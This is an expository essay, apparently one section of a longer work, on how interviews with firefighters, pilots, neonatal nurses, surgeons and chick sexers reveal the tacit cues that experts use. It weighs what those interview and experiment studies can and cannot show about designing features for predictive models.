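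The study produced a list of 41 cues in five groups. The last column of the table is a hypothetical engineer's plan for getting the same information into a model, and isn't part of the study.

| Group | Cues | Examples | Where a model might get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 11 | Cracked walls, gas cylinders, smoke that suggests an explosion is near | Cameras, building plans, inspection records |
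| Nature of the problem | 14 | Colour and smell of smoke, movement of flames, vibration of the ground | Cameras, gas detectors, vibration sensors |
| Environment | 7 | Wind speed, slope of the street, distance to water | Weather services and maps |
| Emotion | 5 | Shouts for help, panic in the crowd | Emergency calls, microphones |
| Command | 4 | Number of fire engines, height of the building, rank of the officer in charge | Dispatch records and building plans |

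Suppose a fire service has a model that forecasts how a fire will spread through a building from the floor plan, heat detector readings and local weather. The model already has at least seven of the 41: the building's type, size and height, the wind's speed and direction, the outdoor temperature and the room temperatures. Several others are hardly tacit. An officer can easily say how many fire engines are present, and in Britain a more senior officer has to take over when there are five.

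This model most obviously lacks cues from the look and smell of the smoke, cracks in the walls and the behaviour of bystanders. Some other cues on the list may add little. For example, the heat detectors may already capture most of what an officer learns from the size of the flames. The list also doesn't include how many officers mentioned each cue or how often it was right, so an engineer can't use it to decide which camera or sensor to buy first.

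The officers' words are often more informative than the entries in the list. One British crew commander with 23 years' service described opening a door and seeing smoke come out, then suddenly get sucked back in. He explained that the fire is short of oxygen, so the crew pulls the door shut. Fresh air could otherwise set off a backdraft, an explosion of hot smoke. Sometimes the smoke pulses in and out, which is another danger sign. The list records this only as "smoke behaviour", but an engineer could use the description to measure which way smoke moves through an opening from one second to the next.

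Other cues need more context than a single entry can give. A strong wind spreads the fire and endangers crews, but still air lets smoke thicken until they have trouble communicating. A model that assumes more wind always means more danger would underestimate the danger on calm days. One officer took people shouting outside a building as a sign of a serious fire, but another had learned to discount this cue and warned that crowds scream at small fires too. The study gives no figures for judging how much the cue should be discounted.

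The five groups of cues started from those that the British and Nigerian officers had in common, so they are likely to miss signs that matter in only one country. Officers who work in such different conditions mention many of the same signs, which is reassuring, but some of that agreement may come from training and manuals.

### Helicopter pilots' accounts of incidents

Interviews with pilots might yield more precise cues, since instruments display much of what pilots respond to. Plant and Stanton interviewed 20 helicopter pilots for *The development of the Schema-Action-World (SAW) taxonomy for understanding decision making*. Eight flew for the military, and the others worked in jobs such as search and rescue, passenger transport and police flying. The 20 pilots had flown between 1,150 and 13,000 hours, with an average of 5,942. The incidents they described included technical failures, bad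 weather and false warnings.

The researchers divided the transcripts into 904 short segments and sorted these into three kinds: what the pilot already knew or expected, what the pilot did, and what information was in the surroundings. The first kind had 6 subtypes and the other two had 11 each, 28 in all. They then counted how often a segment of one subtype directly followed a segment of another. They treated subtypes with many such links as more important in the pilots' decisions.

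This method shows how pilots organise an account of an incident, but it is a poor way to find cues. The category for information in the surroundings includes things that were only potentially available, so a segment about a warning light doesn't necessarily mean that the light influenced the pilot. A subject may also have many links because it comes up in every part of the story, as fuel might even if it made no difference to the pilot's decisions.

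Only 9% of the segments, or about four per pilot, concerned the period before the incident began. Another 23% concerned the onset of the problem, and the rest dealt with the pilot's response. A model meant to predict trouble would need cues from the period the pilots discussed least. Perhaps there was little to notice then, or perhaps pilots who are asked for a story naturally start where it gets exciting.

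### Teaching pilots to read the weather

If a list of cues captures something real, teaching it to other people should change what they do. In *Weatherwise*, Wiggins and O'Hare tested a computer course that taught pilots who fly by sight to recognise the cues of worsening weather. They assigned 66 pilots to one of two groups, asked them about their use of the cues, and measured their performance. After the course, pilots were more likely to report using the cues, and there was some evidence that they made weather-related decisions in better time.

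The performance result is more valuable than the pilots' answers, which may reflect what they know they are supposed to say after a course on cues. But researchers can't tell from a more timely decision which cue led to it, or whether the course only made pilots warier of bad weather. To find out, they would have to teach different cues to different groups and see whose decisions improved.

Paying more attention to cues doesn't always make pilots more cautious. Wiggins selected 20 pilots to represent two styles of using cues and had them fly a simulated route on which the weather gradually got worse. Those who made greater use of cues were more likely to continue as planned, while the others were more likely to descend or divert. The first group may have been skilled enough to see that it was safe to continue, or they may have been slow to abandon a plan that was no longer good, which is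 a familiar cause of accidents. Without an independent standard for when a pilot should turn back, we can't tell whether continuing showed expertise or was a mistake.

A model trained on the decisions of pilots who use many cues would also learn to continue in conditions where other pilots turn around. Engineers would have to judge whether this made it a better guide by what happened to the flights that continued, rather than by how skilfully the pilots could describe the clouds.

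### Where airline pilots look

In an airliner simulator, researchers can set up a situation in which they know the cue, the right response and when the pilot needs to act. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens did this with 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described the design before the results were in. The pilots flew a simulated flight of about an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded their eye movements. The researchers changed clearances during the flight, interfered with some of the displays and tested the pilots afterwards on how the automation worked.

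One of the events concerned the autopilot's mode, which appears as a short label on the main flight display. In VNAV PTH mode, the aircraft follows its programmed path and starts to descend at the planned point. The researchers arranged for it to be in VNAV ALT mode instead, where it stays level past that point. To descend on time, the pilot had to notice that the label read VNAV ALT and change the mode.

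Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that only 4 of the 20 pilots had the right mode in place before the descent. Nine of the other 16 had looked directly at the label showing the wrong mode and done nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. Throughout the flight, pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the state of the automation.

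The captain in the burning house apparently responded to signs that no instrument had recorded. In the 747, by contrast, the autopilot mode label was on the display and the aircraft's computers had the same information, but most of the pilots failed to act on it. A learned model that received the mode as an input might do better than they did. An interviewer who asked these pilots for their cues would probably not hear about the label, so lists of cues from experts can leave out signs that the experts themselves neglect.

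The nine pilots also show why a record of eye movements can't replace an interview. An engineer who assumed that pilots use every cue they look at would wrongly conclude that these pilots had taken account of the mode. Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why pilots can look at something without noticing it. Their minds wander, or they stare at a display while working out a complicated radio instruction. They may also fail to see what they don't expect. In a well-known experiment, nearly half of the people following the action in a video missed someone in a gorilla suit walking through it. Sometimes a pilot sees the label but doesn't know what it implies, which is why Sarter's team tested the pilots' knowledge after the flight.

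Eye tracking can also miss cues that affect pilots without their looking directly at them, because pilots can pick up movement from the corner of the eye, such as a rapidly changing altitude reading or the other pilot reaching for a control. Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence. A pilot who changes the mode in time has very likely noticed the label and understood it. Researchers can also briefly hide the display and ask for the current value of a reading, or ask pilots to say aloud when something differs from what they expect.

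There may be no single correct pattern of looking. *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, a later simulator study by Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, found that pilots who successfully completed the challenges seemed to concentrate on the displays most relevant to each one, shifting between the main flight display and the navigation display as the problem required. A fixed list of important instruments would not capture these shifts, and neither would a model that kept each instrument's weight constant throughout the flight.

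Simulators like these could provide the check that the fireground studies lack. After the flight, an interviewer could go through the descent with each pilot in the usual way and ask which readings had mattered and when. The researchers would know which signs they had planted, and could compare the pilot's answers with their eye movements and actions. They could also repeat the descent with one sign removed. If pilots who had named that sign acted the same way without it, the interview probably hadn't identified the cue they were using.

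## Interview studies of nurses

Studies of nurses have an advantage over studies of firefighters and pilots because a later test can often show whether the patient was ill. If a nurse suspects sepsis in a newborn, the laboratory can try to grow bacteria from the infant's blood. Researchers have used critical decision interviews to find out what nurses notice before such results arrive. Much of this work took place in neonatal intensive care, where the patients can't describe their symptoms.

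### Signs of sepsis that textbooks lacked

In *Critical decision method* (1993), Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used interviews to turn the intuition of neonatal intensive care nurses into concrete signs that others could look for. According to the review *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (2019), 36% of the cues that the expert nurses had used to correctly diagnose early sepsis appeared in neither the medical literature nor training materials. The missing cues included "sick eyes", poor muscle tone and edema (swelling caused by fluid). Textbooks and training materials for nurses later included them.

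A hospital's data can partly capture a cue that textbooks leave out. Edema adds fluid weight, so an infant's weight chart may already partly reflect it. Staff score muscle tone minutes after birth as part of the Apgar score, a quick check of a newborn's condition, but may not record it again when an infection sets in days later. Recording "sick eyes" would require a camera or a nurse's rating, and someone would first have to work out what makes eyes look sick. Now that these cues are in textbooks, a language model was probably trained on text about them, including that limp infants may have sepsis, but it would still need data on whether a particular infant is limp.

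The researchers also planned to have both highly experienced and novice nurses evaluate the profile of nursing decisions that came out of the interviews, according to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding. Militello reports that a separate sample of nurses judged the findings of this line of research accurate, useful and specific, so the cues are unlikely to be the quirks of a few individuals. However, these nurses could only compare the cues with their own experience, and people who learned the same job in the same way can share a mistaken belief. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence than a comparison with blood cultures would be.

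### The enterocolitis interviews

In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) applied the same method to necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of premature infants. The disease kills part of the bowel, which often perforates. Militello cites estimates that it affects 1% to 7.7% of infants admitted to neonatal intensive care units (NICUs) and kills 20% to 40% of those who develop it. Nurses can easily mistake its early signs for those of an immature digestive system.

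She interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals. Nurse managers had nominated 14 of them as experts in assessing patients, and these 14 averaged ten years of experience in neonatal intensive care. The other five had one to three years. Each interview lasted one and a half to two hours and began with a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected the disease.

Militello divided the accounts into 117 shifts in assessment, meaning changes in how the nurse saw the infant. Each incident contained between 1 and 11 of them. For each one, coders noted the cues, the nurse's level of concern, whether she suspected enterocolitis and what she did.

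Two people independently coded a random sample of 24 shifts. Militello measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two coders agree on 80% of cases and would have agreed on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.5. Militello's coders reached 0.808 for cues, 0.815 for level of concern, 0.739 for suspicion of the disease and 0.495 for the nurse's actions. One coder then coded the remaining material. The 1985 fireground study had no formal check of this kind, but Militello's sample of 24 shifts was small, and the coders often disagreed about actions.

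Kappa here measures whether two coders find the same cues in a transcript. Two coders can agree that a nurse mentioned the cue "look of the infant" without knowing what look she meant. A hospital that wanted to add this cue to its charts would need a different test, in which two nurses separately rate the same infants. If the nurses seldom agree about which infants look ill, a model will learn little from their ratings.

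### What a cue means for a particular infant

Nursing textbooks of the time often listed the signs of enterocolitis without separating early signs from late ones. Militello sorted the nurses' cues into early bowel signs, signs of infection and late bowel signs, and found that nurses responded differently to different combinations.

| What the nurse finds | What she usually does |
|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs, such as a larger girth, vomiting or traces of blood in the stool | Begins to suspect the disease and looks for more bowel signs and signs of infection |
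| Two or more early bowel signs together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or more frequent pauses in breathing | Tells a doctor or the charge nurse, so that they can stop feeds and examine the infant |
| Any late bowel sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen | Calls the doctor immediately |

An engineer could program these rules in a few lines, but an infant with one bowel sign and several signs of infection doesn't fit any of the rows. The engineer would have to ask the nurses about such infants or fit a model that learns from records how much each combination matters. The model would have to let one sign change the weight of another, and the records would need to include enough infants with both kinds of sign.

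The same sign can also mean different things in different infants. When experienced nurses noticed something unusual, they searched the infant's chart for an explanation. For example, a drop in activity would be less worrying in an infant who had just received a sedative. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* (Gazarian, 2012) reviewed eight nursing studies that used the method. Five of them dealt with clinical cues, for problems ranging from impending cardiac arrest to aggression in patients with brain injuries. Nurses in these studies relied on patterns of subtle signs over time rather than on any single cue, and they constantly compared the patient's present state with an earlier one.

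This suggests that models sometimes lack comparisons rather than measurements. A girth of 25 centimetres is of little use to a model without yesterday's figure of 23 and the time of the infant's last feed. If the ward already records all this, engineers can calculate the change from existing data without a new sensor. Judging how an infant looks may also depend on comparison. A nurse who has cared for the same infant for a week knows how that infant normally looks, but a single picture doesn't show this.

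### Why experience made little difference

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experts' strategies and those of the less experienced nurses. She suggests that the second group was too experienced. All five had spent at least two years in nursing, which may be long enough to learn how to assess the disease.

Other explanations are possible. With only five nurses in one group, Militello could easily have missed a moderate difference. She also compared what nurses said, and the two groups may know the same signs but differ in how soon they spot them in a real infant. All the nurses described cases whose outcomes they already knew and had probably discussed with colleagues, so a less experienced nurse may have learned afterwards which signs had mattered.

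If two years are enough, a hospital looking for candidate features can interview many more people. But the result doesn't show that either group was accurate, because managers chose the experts by reputation and Militello didn't score anyone's assessments.

Doctors at the very start of their careers do seem to differ from experts. In *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training*, Patterson, Militello and colleagues (2016) compared four interns with six expert faculty physicians, all from the group of 14 doctors in the Cincinnati sepsis interviews. The faculty physicians described more hypothesis testing and more violated expectations than the interns did. For example, a doctor might expect a child to improve after receiving fluids and find that the child doesn't, much as the fire captain found that the room stayed hot after he sprayed it with water. This difference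 fits Militello's suggestion that her less experienced nurses were already past the novice stage, but 14 interviews with doctors rather than nurses are not enough to confirm it.

### Training built on the interviews

The Cincinnati team turned its interviews into five scenarios in which a child has sepsis, including one that at first looks like simple fluid loss. In a sixth scenario, the child has an abnormally fast heart rhythm that doctors could mistake for sepsis. Several interviewees had described children who deteriorated slowly, so the team started its scenarios earlier in the illness than hospital simulations usually do.

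Before teaching with the scenarios, the team asked 18 physicians to work through four, three with sepsis and one without. The physicians recognised sepsis in 19 of the 54 simulations where it was present (35%). The experts' odds of recognising it were 2.6 times those of the novices, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 13.8. Militello treats this as evidence that experienced physicians were more likely to recognise sepsis, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that, because the experts' true odds could plausibly be half those of the novices.

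Physicians who recognised sepsis also tended to score higher on overall case management, which is unsurprising, since knowing the diagnosis helps a doctor treat the patient. A physician who diagnosed sepsis in every child would have been right in all three sepsis simulations, but Militello doesn't report how often physicians diagnosed it in the child who didn't have it.

The 18 physicians were testing the scenarios, so the results don't show whether the training works. The evidence for its effectiveness comes from the hospital's experience. By the end of 2022, the hospital was running the sepsis scenarios in 45 two-hour sessions a year, and its faculty reported that residents had become better at recognising sepsis. Some units that residents didn't cover had recently missed a series of sepsis cases. Militello suggests that this was a kind of natural experiment, though she accepts that nobody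 can know for certain. But these units had different staff, the surgical units also had different patients, and she doesn't say how many cases were missed in the units that residents did cover. The abstract of her thesis states that the training improved patient outcomes, but the chapter about the training contains no patient data.

As with the weather course for pilots, even if the training works, the cues from the interviews may not be the reason, because residents who attend also get practice and a regular reminder to think of sepsis.

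*Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (Saravanan, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent project to design a curriculum for teaching nursing students to recognise sepsis in adults. The researchers used critical decision interviews to model the main decisions involved and to write realistic scenarios. They also ran a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer questions over several rounds, revising their answers after seeing a summary of the group's, until they largely agree. The panel of sepsis leaders agreed on how to teach the subject and what the curriculum should contain.

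A panel can keep one interviewee's odd habits out of a curriculum, but it can also remove a good cue that only a few people have noticed, such as "sick eyes" before 1993. The experts on a panel can also all be wrong about the same sign, because they draw on the same kind of experience as the interviewees.

### Wrong hunches and infants who stay well

To judge whether a cue works, researchers need to know about cases in which it misled someone. In her enterocolitis study, after each nurse had described a correct hunch, Militello asked for a case in which the nurse had wrongly suspected the disease and one in which the nurse had missed the early signs or blamed another problem. If a sign came up as often in wrong hunches as in correct ones, it would be a poor reason to call a doctor. The missed cases might reveal infants who became ill without the usual signs.

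However, Militello sorted the cues by how concerned the nurse was, not by the three kinds of case. Nurses mentioned an increase in girth in 8 of the 28 shifts at the lowest level of concern, for example, and in 9 of the 20 at the next level. These figures show which signs went with worry, but a nurse can be just as worried about an infant who turns out to be well. There may also have been few wrong hunches and missed cases to analyse. The average of 3.8 shifts per incident implies about 31 incidents, so if each of the 19 nurses described one correct hunch, only about 12 were left for the other two kinds.

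Reporting the correct and wrong hunches separately would still not have produced error rates. If an interviewer asks for one of each, nurses will supply one of each however often they are right. Some of the hunches counted as wrong may also have been right, because doctors may have prevented the disease by stopping the infant's feeds in time.

There is also a group of infants that none of these questions covers. They are the ones who showed a sign for an afternoon, didn't worry anyone and went home healthy. An interview about memorable incidents will almost never turn them up, but they largely determine what a sign is worth. Write D for the disease and C for the cue. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an infant with the cue has or will develop the disease is

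P(D | C) = P(C | D) P(D) / [P(C | D) P(D) + P(C | no D) P(no D)]

Interviews can give a rough idea of P(C | D), how often the cue appears in infants with the disease, but they don't give P(C | no D), how often it appears in infants without the disease.

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 infants to neonatal intensive care and 50 develop enterocolitis, a rate within the range Militello cites. Nurses see a certain sign in 40 of the 50. If 570 of the other 950 infants also show the sign, 40 of the 610 infants with it have the disease, or 7%, barely more than the 5% risk for all infants. If only 19 of the others show it, the figure is 40 out of 59, or 68%. Nurses could tell the same stories in both cases, because four out of five infants who became ill had the sign.

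None of these interview studies measured how often a cue appears in infants who stay well. Militello writes that all the early signs of enterocolitis are likely to appear at some point during an infant's stay, which suggests that they are also common in infants who stay well. If so, a model that recorded only whether an infant had ever shown a sign would learn almost nothing from it. The model would need data on when the sign appeared and what else appeared around the same time. Militello also proposes that electronic charts highlight values outside the expected range, such as an increase in girth. If nearly every infant has such a value sooner or later, highlighting each one separately would produce many false alarms.

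In American Nurse's *Infants in peril*, the neonatal nurse practitioner Lori Baas Rubarth warns that signs of sepsis such as lethargy, poor feeding and pale or greyish skin occur in many healthy newborns. She developed a scale that gives points for eight clinical signs, including poor muscle tone, and five laboratory markers. At her chosen cutoff of 10 points, the scale did not distinguish sepsis well from other conditions, and infants with breathing trouble also scored high. A cutoff of 14 was more specific, but Rubarth kept the lower one because she considered it better to treat too many infants than to miss one with sepsis.

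She also reports a negative predictive value of 97%, which means that 97% of the newborns who scored below 10 did not have sepsis. This figure depends on how common sepsis was among the newborns she tested. If only 3% of them had it, a scale that assigned points at random would have done equally well.

Researchers can measure false alarms directly if they include cases in which nothing is wrong. Gregg (2015), in *Nurses' Problem Detection of Infection Risk*, did this in an experiment on infections that patients catch in hospital. Nurses read case studies, only some of which involved an infection, and Gregg measured how well they told the two kinds apart. Time pressure seemed to make them worse at this. Experienced nurses were more likely to identify the problem correctly once they had seen more information.

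Case studies can't show how often a sign appears on a real ward, because the experimenter decides how many patients have an infection and which signs they show. The experimenter also describes each sign to the nurse, who at the cotside would have to notice that an infant has turned grey. To measure how often the signs occur, nurses would have to check every infant at fixed times, including the ones nobody is worried about.

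## Experiments on what expert accounts leave out

The interviews with firefighters, pilots and nurses produced lists of cues, but the researchers usually couldn't tell what the lists left out. To measure omissions, researchers need something to compare an expert's account with. A comparison is easier to get for routine tasks, because researchers can film an expert at work, question several experts about the same steps, or give novices the same problems.

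Practice creates gaps in an expert's account. A trainee surgeon learning to steer a scope around a bend in the bowel has to think about each movement, and so can describe it. After enough practice the movements run together, and the surgeon thinks only about getting past the bend. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) describes this as a change from declarative knowledge (conscious knowledge of facts) to procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something, largely without awareness). Experts then fail to notice or mention steps and difficulties that have become automatic, which is known as an expert blind spot.

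### Surgeons describing their own procedures

Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* that surgical training relies heavily on experts' ability to describe a procedure completely and accurately. Sullivan's team tested that ability by filming three colorectal surgeons, all considered outstanding teachers by their department, as they taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The learners were junior residents who only watched.

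Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and tried to add anything they had left out. A researcher then reviewed the films and asked the surgeons probe questions about their decisions. From these interviews, the team drew up a list of 26 essential steps and a list of decision points, and scored what each surgeon had said while teaching.

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decision points described |
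|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

A surgeon who told the resident to pass the scope through the bend near the spleen got credit for mentioning that step, but got credit for explaining it only if they also said how to do it. The paper gives the number of decision points as 14 in some places and 16 in others. The correct number is probably 16, because Surgeon B's 25% would be 4 of 16 decisions but 3.5 of 14.

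*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar test with the cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it, interviewed them, and interviewed three more surgeons to help establish a list of 46 steps. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge (71%), 14 of the 27 actions (51%) and 3.6 of the 5 decisions (73%). They explained how to perform only 13% of the actions.

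Yates, Feldon and Clark state as a general rule in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. The cricothyrotomy result fits that figure, but it comes from three surgeons and five decisions, or about 11 omissions out of a possible 15. In the colonoscopy study, the surgeons omitted between 57% and 75% of the decisions. These two studies support the claim that surgeons leave out more than half of their decisions when they teach, but are too small to establish a rate for experts in general.

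### Whether a list pooled from experts is complete

An omission rate also depends on the list the researchers compare the account with. Sullivan and colleagues found no established standard for colonoscopy, so they built their list from interviews with the same three surgeons, and a single analyst did the work. They acknowledge that other experts might have given different results.

Some omissions may not matter. The colonoscopy list includes obtaining consent, checking that the equipment works and lubricating the scope. A surgeon may not mention these because the resident already knows them or can see them happening, and the researchers scored only what the surgeon said. Other items may not have come up. A surgeon has to choose between a hot and a cold snare (a wire loop for removing growths) only if the patient has a growth. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that a more difficult case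 might have led the surgeons to say more.

The list can also make experts' accounts look more complete than they are. A step gets onto the list only if at least one surgeon can describe it when asked. If all the surgeons respond to a sign that none can name, the sign won't be on the list, and leaving it out of an account won't count as an omission. These studies therefore measure what experts leave out unprompted but can say when questioned. Sullivan and colleagues write that experts have "literally lost access" to automatic steps, but the surgeons who had left steps out while teaching helped to supply them in the interviews. Much of the missing knowledge was apparently what Collins calls relational.

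A better test of completeness would be whether novices can do the task by following the list. Sullivan and colleagues cite two randomised studies in surgery in which trainees learned better from a curriculum based on this kind of interview. However, Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier studies of such instruction didn't separate the effect of where the content came from from the effect of how the lessons were designed. The trainees may have done better because the lessons were better organised rather than because they included the missing steps.

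Some omissions also point to data that a learned model would lack. One decision on the colonoscopy list is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm, which presumably depends partly on the resistance felt through the scope. A sensor could record that force, which a film of the procedure doesn't capture.

### Misjudging what beginners find hard

Studies of mathematics teachers suggest that experts may not know where a novice would go wrong, although interviewers often ask them. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, asked 48 trainee secondary teachers to rank algebra and arithmetic problems by how difficult students would find them. Some problems were equations, such as 4x + 10 = 50. Others put the same kind of calculation into words or a story, such as four tickets and a ten-dollar parking fee that cost 50 dollars in total. Trainees with more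 advanced mathematics education were more likely to think that students had to master equations before they could solve word problems.

Nathan (2004) reports that 76% of 67 educators expected equations to be the easiest problems for algebra students. The educators called equations "straightforward" and "pure". But students found them the hardest, even though the researchers had carefully matched the problems. The student results came from two groups, of 76 and 171, so they are unlikely to be a fluke.

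Lo (2006) repeated the ranking task with 40 trainee teachers in *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, and the finding about trainees held up. But one trainee Lo interviewed knew a lot of algebra and still didn't put equations first, so mathematical knowledge doesn't make the mistake inevitable. *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers* adds that the design of the task affects how much teachers overestimate novices.

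Automatic skill may not cause this mistake. According to Lo, earlier work found that teachers' rankings closely matched the order implicit in textbooks, so teachers may have learned a mistaken theory of how students progress. In Nathan and Petrosino's study, the trainees with more advanced mathematics had also taken fewer courses on how to teach the subject, which could explain some of the difference.

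Pamela Hinds found a similar bias with a task that has no textbook order. In the late 1990s, she and her team asked people to predict how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would take to learn simple tasks, such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. According to the training company OpenSesame, the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time a beginner needed.

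To test whether experts do better when they set their own knowledge aside, Tullis and Feder (2022) had people study facts and predict what novices would know. Studying made people's own experience a worse guide to what novices knew, and they relied on it less as they learned. Reducing that reliance further didn't improve their predictions. Tullis and Feder conclude that people who have learned something lack diagnostic cues about what others know. For example, someone who struggles to recall a capital city can tell that the question is hard, but someone who has just studied the answer no longer has that cue.

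If this is right, asking an expert to imagine being a novice will often produce a poor answer. Asking about mistakes the expert has seen novices make should work better, because it draws on evidence about novices. The hospital consultants who recalled junior doctors' errors had seen such mistakes, but an expert who has never taught anyone may not have. None of these experiments tested the novice-error probe on its own, so its advantage over a direct question about cues is still a plausible guess.

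### Comparing ways of asking

The cricothyrotomy study directly measured how much prompting adds. At the start of each interview, the experts described the procedure without help, covering an average of 20 of the 46 steps (44%). After the interviewer's questions, they had covered 31 (66%), still leaving out about a third. The questions always came second, so some of the gain may be due to having more time or a second attempt. The colonoscopy researchers gave their surgeons a second attempt without probes but scored only the teaching sessions, so their results don't show how much a second attempt adds by itself.

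The quality of the answers also depends on the interviewer. Militello tested whether beginners could use the shorter interviews she had developed for the US Navy. She recruited 23 psychology graduate students who were new to cognitive task analysis and gave them a six-hour workshop on the methods. Twelve then interviewed civilian firefighters, and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. Subject experts and cognitive psychologists rated the resulting materials without knowing which interview group each student was in. Militello concludes that the students elicited accurate and relevant information about the thinking the jobs required.

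That is encouraging for an engineering team that can't hire a specialist interviewer. But the raters judged whether the material was relevant and mainly about thinking, not how much the students missed. The conclusion also doesn't show that the students did better than they would have with their own questions.

Interviews can also be checked by repeating them. Militello cites a study by Taynor and colleagues (1987) in which interviewees reported incidents in the same way three and five months after the first interview. This suggests that experts don't make up a new account each time to please the interviewer.

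A stable account can still be wrong. Suppose a fire officer names 20 cues from a fire and repeats all 20 five months later. If he noticed only 15 at the time and added the other 5 after learning how the fire had started, a quarter of the list is false even though the two interviews match. Repeating the interview can expose a passing guess, but not a mistake that has become part of his story. The first interview may even entrench the mistake, because the officer goes through the story several times and may later remember the interview rather than the fire. Researchers need a record from the time, such as radio traffic or helmet-camera film, to check what was there. Even that can't show which cue influenced his decision, and people sometimes give sincere but false reasons for what they did.

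### A cue for sexing day-old chicks

If a cue is visible in a picture, researchers can test it by teaching it to novices and seeing whether their judgments improve, without relying on anyone's memory. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) did this in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* with a skill reputed to be almost impossible to explain.

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on their feed. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and sorts around 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that expert sexers claim they often have no idea how they decide. Biederman had tried and failed, on and off for almost twenty years, to tell the sexes apart in a published set of pictures.

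Biederman and Shiffrar observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They asked him to circle the part that mattered in each of the same 18 pictures. When they compared the circled parts, they saw that the bump bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed that it distinguished the sexes. The researchers had worked out this difference themselves from the parts he circled, although some other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

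The researchers then asked 36 students and academics with no experience of the task to sort the 18 pictures, half of which showed males. About half of these novices spent a minute reading a sheet that explained where the bump was and how its shape differed between males and females. All 36 then sorted the pictures again in a different order, without being told how they had done the first time. Five professional sexers also sorted the pictures. The last column of the table gives the scores adjusted for how common each type of chick is in commercial flocks.

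| Who sorted the pictures | Correct | Correct, adjusted for how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | 84.1% |

The novices who didn't get the sheet fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so the improvement didn't come from seeing the pictures twice. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between their scores and the professionals' scores rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 afterwards. This suggests that the professionals relied on something close to the cue on the sheet, whether or not they could have described it.

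Biederman and Shiffrar doubt that their novices could have matched the professionals at work. The artist had chosen many rare and difficult types for the pictures, and the professionals had never worked from pictures before. With a live chick, they can squeeze the bump and watch its shape change. The sexers estimated that they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy but more than three years to reach their best, largely because they had to learn rare types. The simple rule can fail for these types, and the sexers seem to recognise each one individually.

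Another problem is that the researchers tested the rule on the same 18 pictures they had studied to find it. A machine learning engineer would test it on new pictures, since a rule derived from a small set may fit that set unusually well. The sexers' own descriptions make it unlikely that the rule was an accident of these pictures, but the 84% score may be too high.

Chick sexers' judgments are easier to check than those of most experts. Sexers settled disagreements by cutting the chick open, and one hatchery in the 1960s paid them a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. Carlson's colleagues therefore had good evidence of their accuracy, whereas managers chose many of the expert nurses by reputation.

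The novices were like a model whose data contain a cue it has not learned to use. Carlson's circles would have greatly helped a model with only 18 labelled pictures, which would have had little chance of finding the difference by itself, but a model with 100,000 labelled photographs probably wouldn't need them. Interviews are therefore likely to be most useful where examples are scarce, as with rare diseases and unusual fires.

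### More experts and earlier questions

Interviewing several experts is the most common remedy for omissions. Sullivan and colleagues chose three because work in other fields suggested that two to five were enough, but they say nobody knows how many surgeons are needed. The cricothyrotomy figures allow a rough calculation. After prompting, the average expert missed 34% of the steps. If experts missed steps independently of one another, the share that three of them would all miss is

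0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 0.04

or 4%. But surgeons with similar training are likely to have the same steps become automatic. In the worst case, all three would miss the same 34%, and the second and third interviews would add nothing. Choosing experts from different hospitals or training programmes should help, because their blind spots are less likely to coincide. It also costs more. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing one hour of focused expertise takes a trained analyst 30 to 35 hours.

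Interviewers can also ask experts questions while they work, before they forget the details. *CLEARFAIRY* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI assistant that does this with people who design websites and apps. The assistant follows what designers do on screen and what they say aloud, and asks a short question when they don't give a sufficient reason for a decision. As it learns from a designer's answers, it starts to suggest reasons that the designer can accept or correct.

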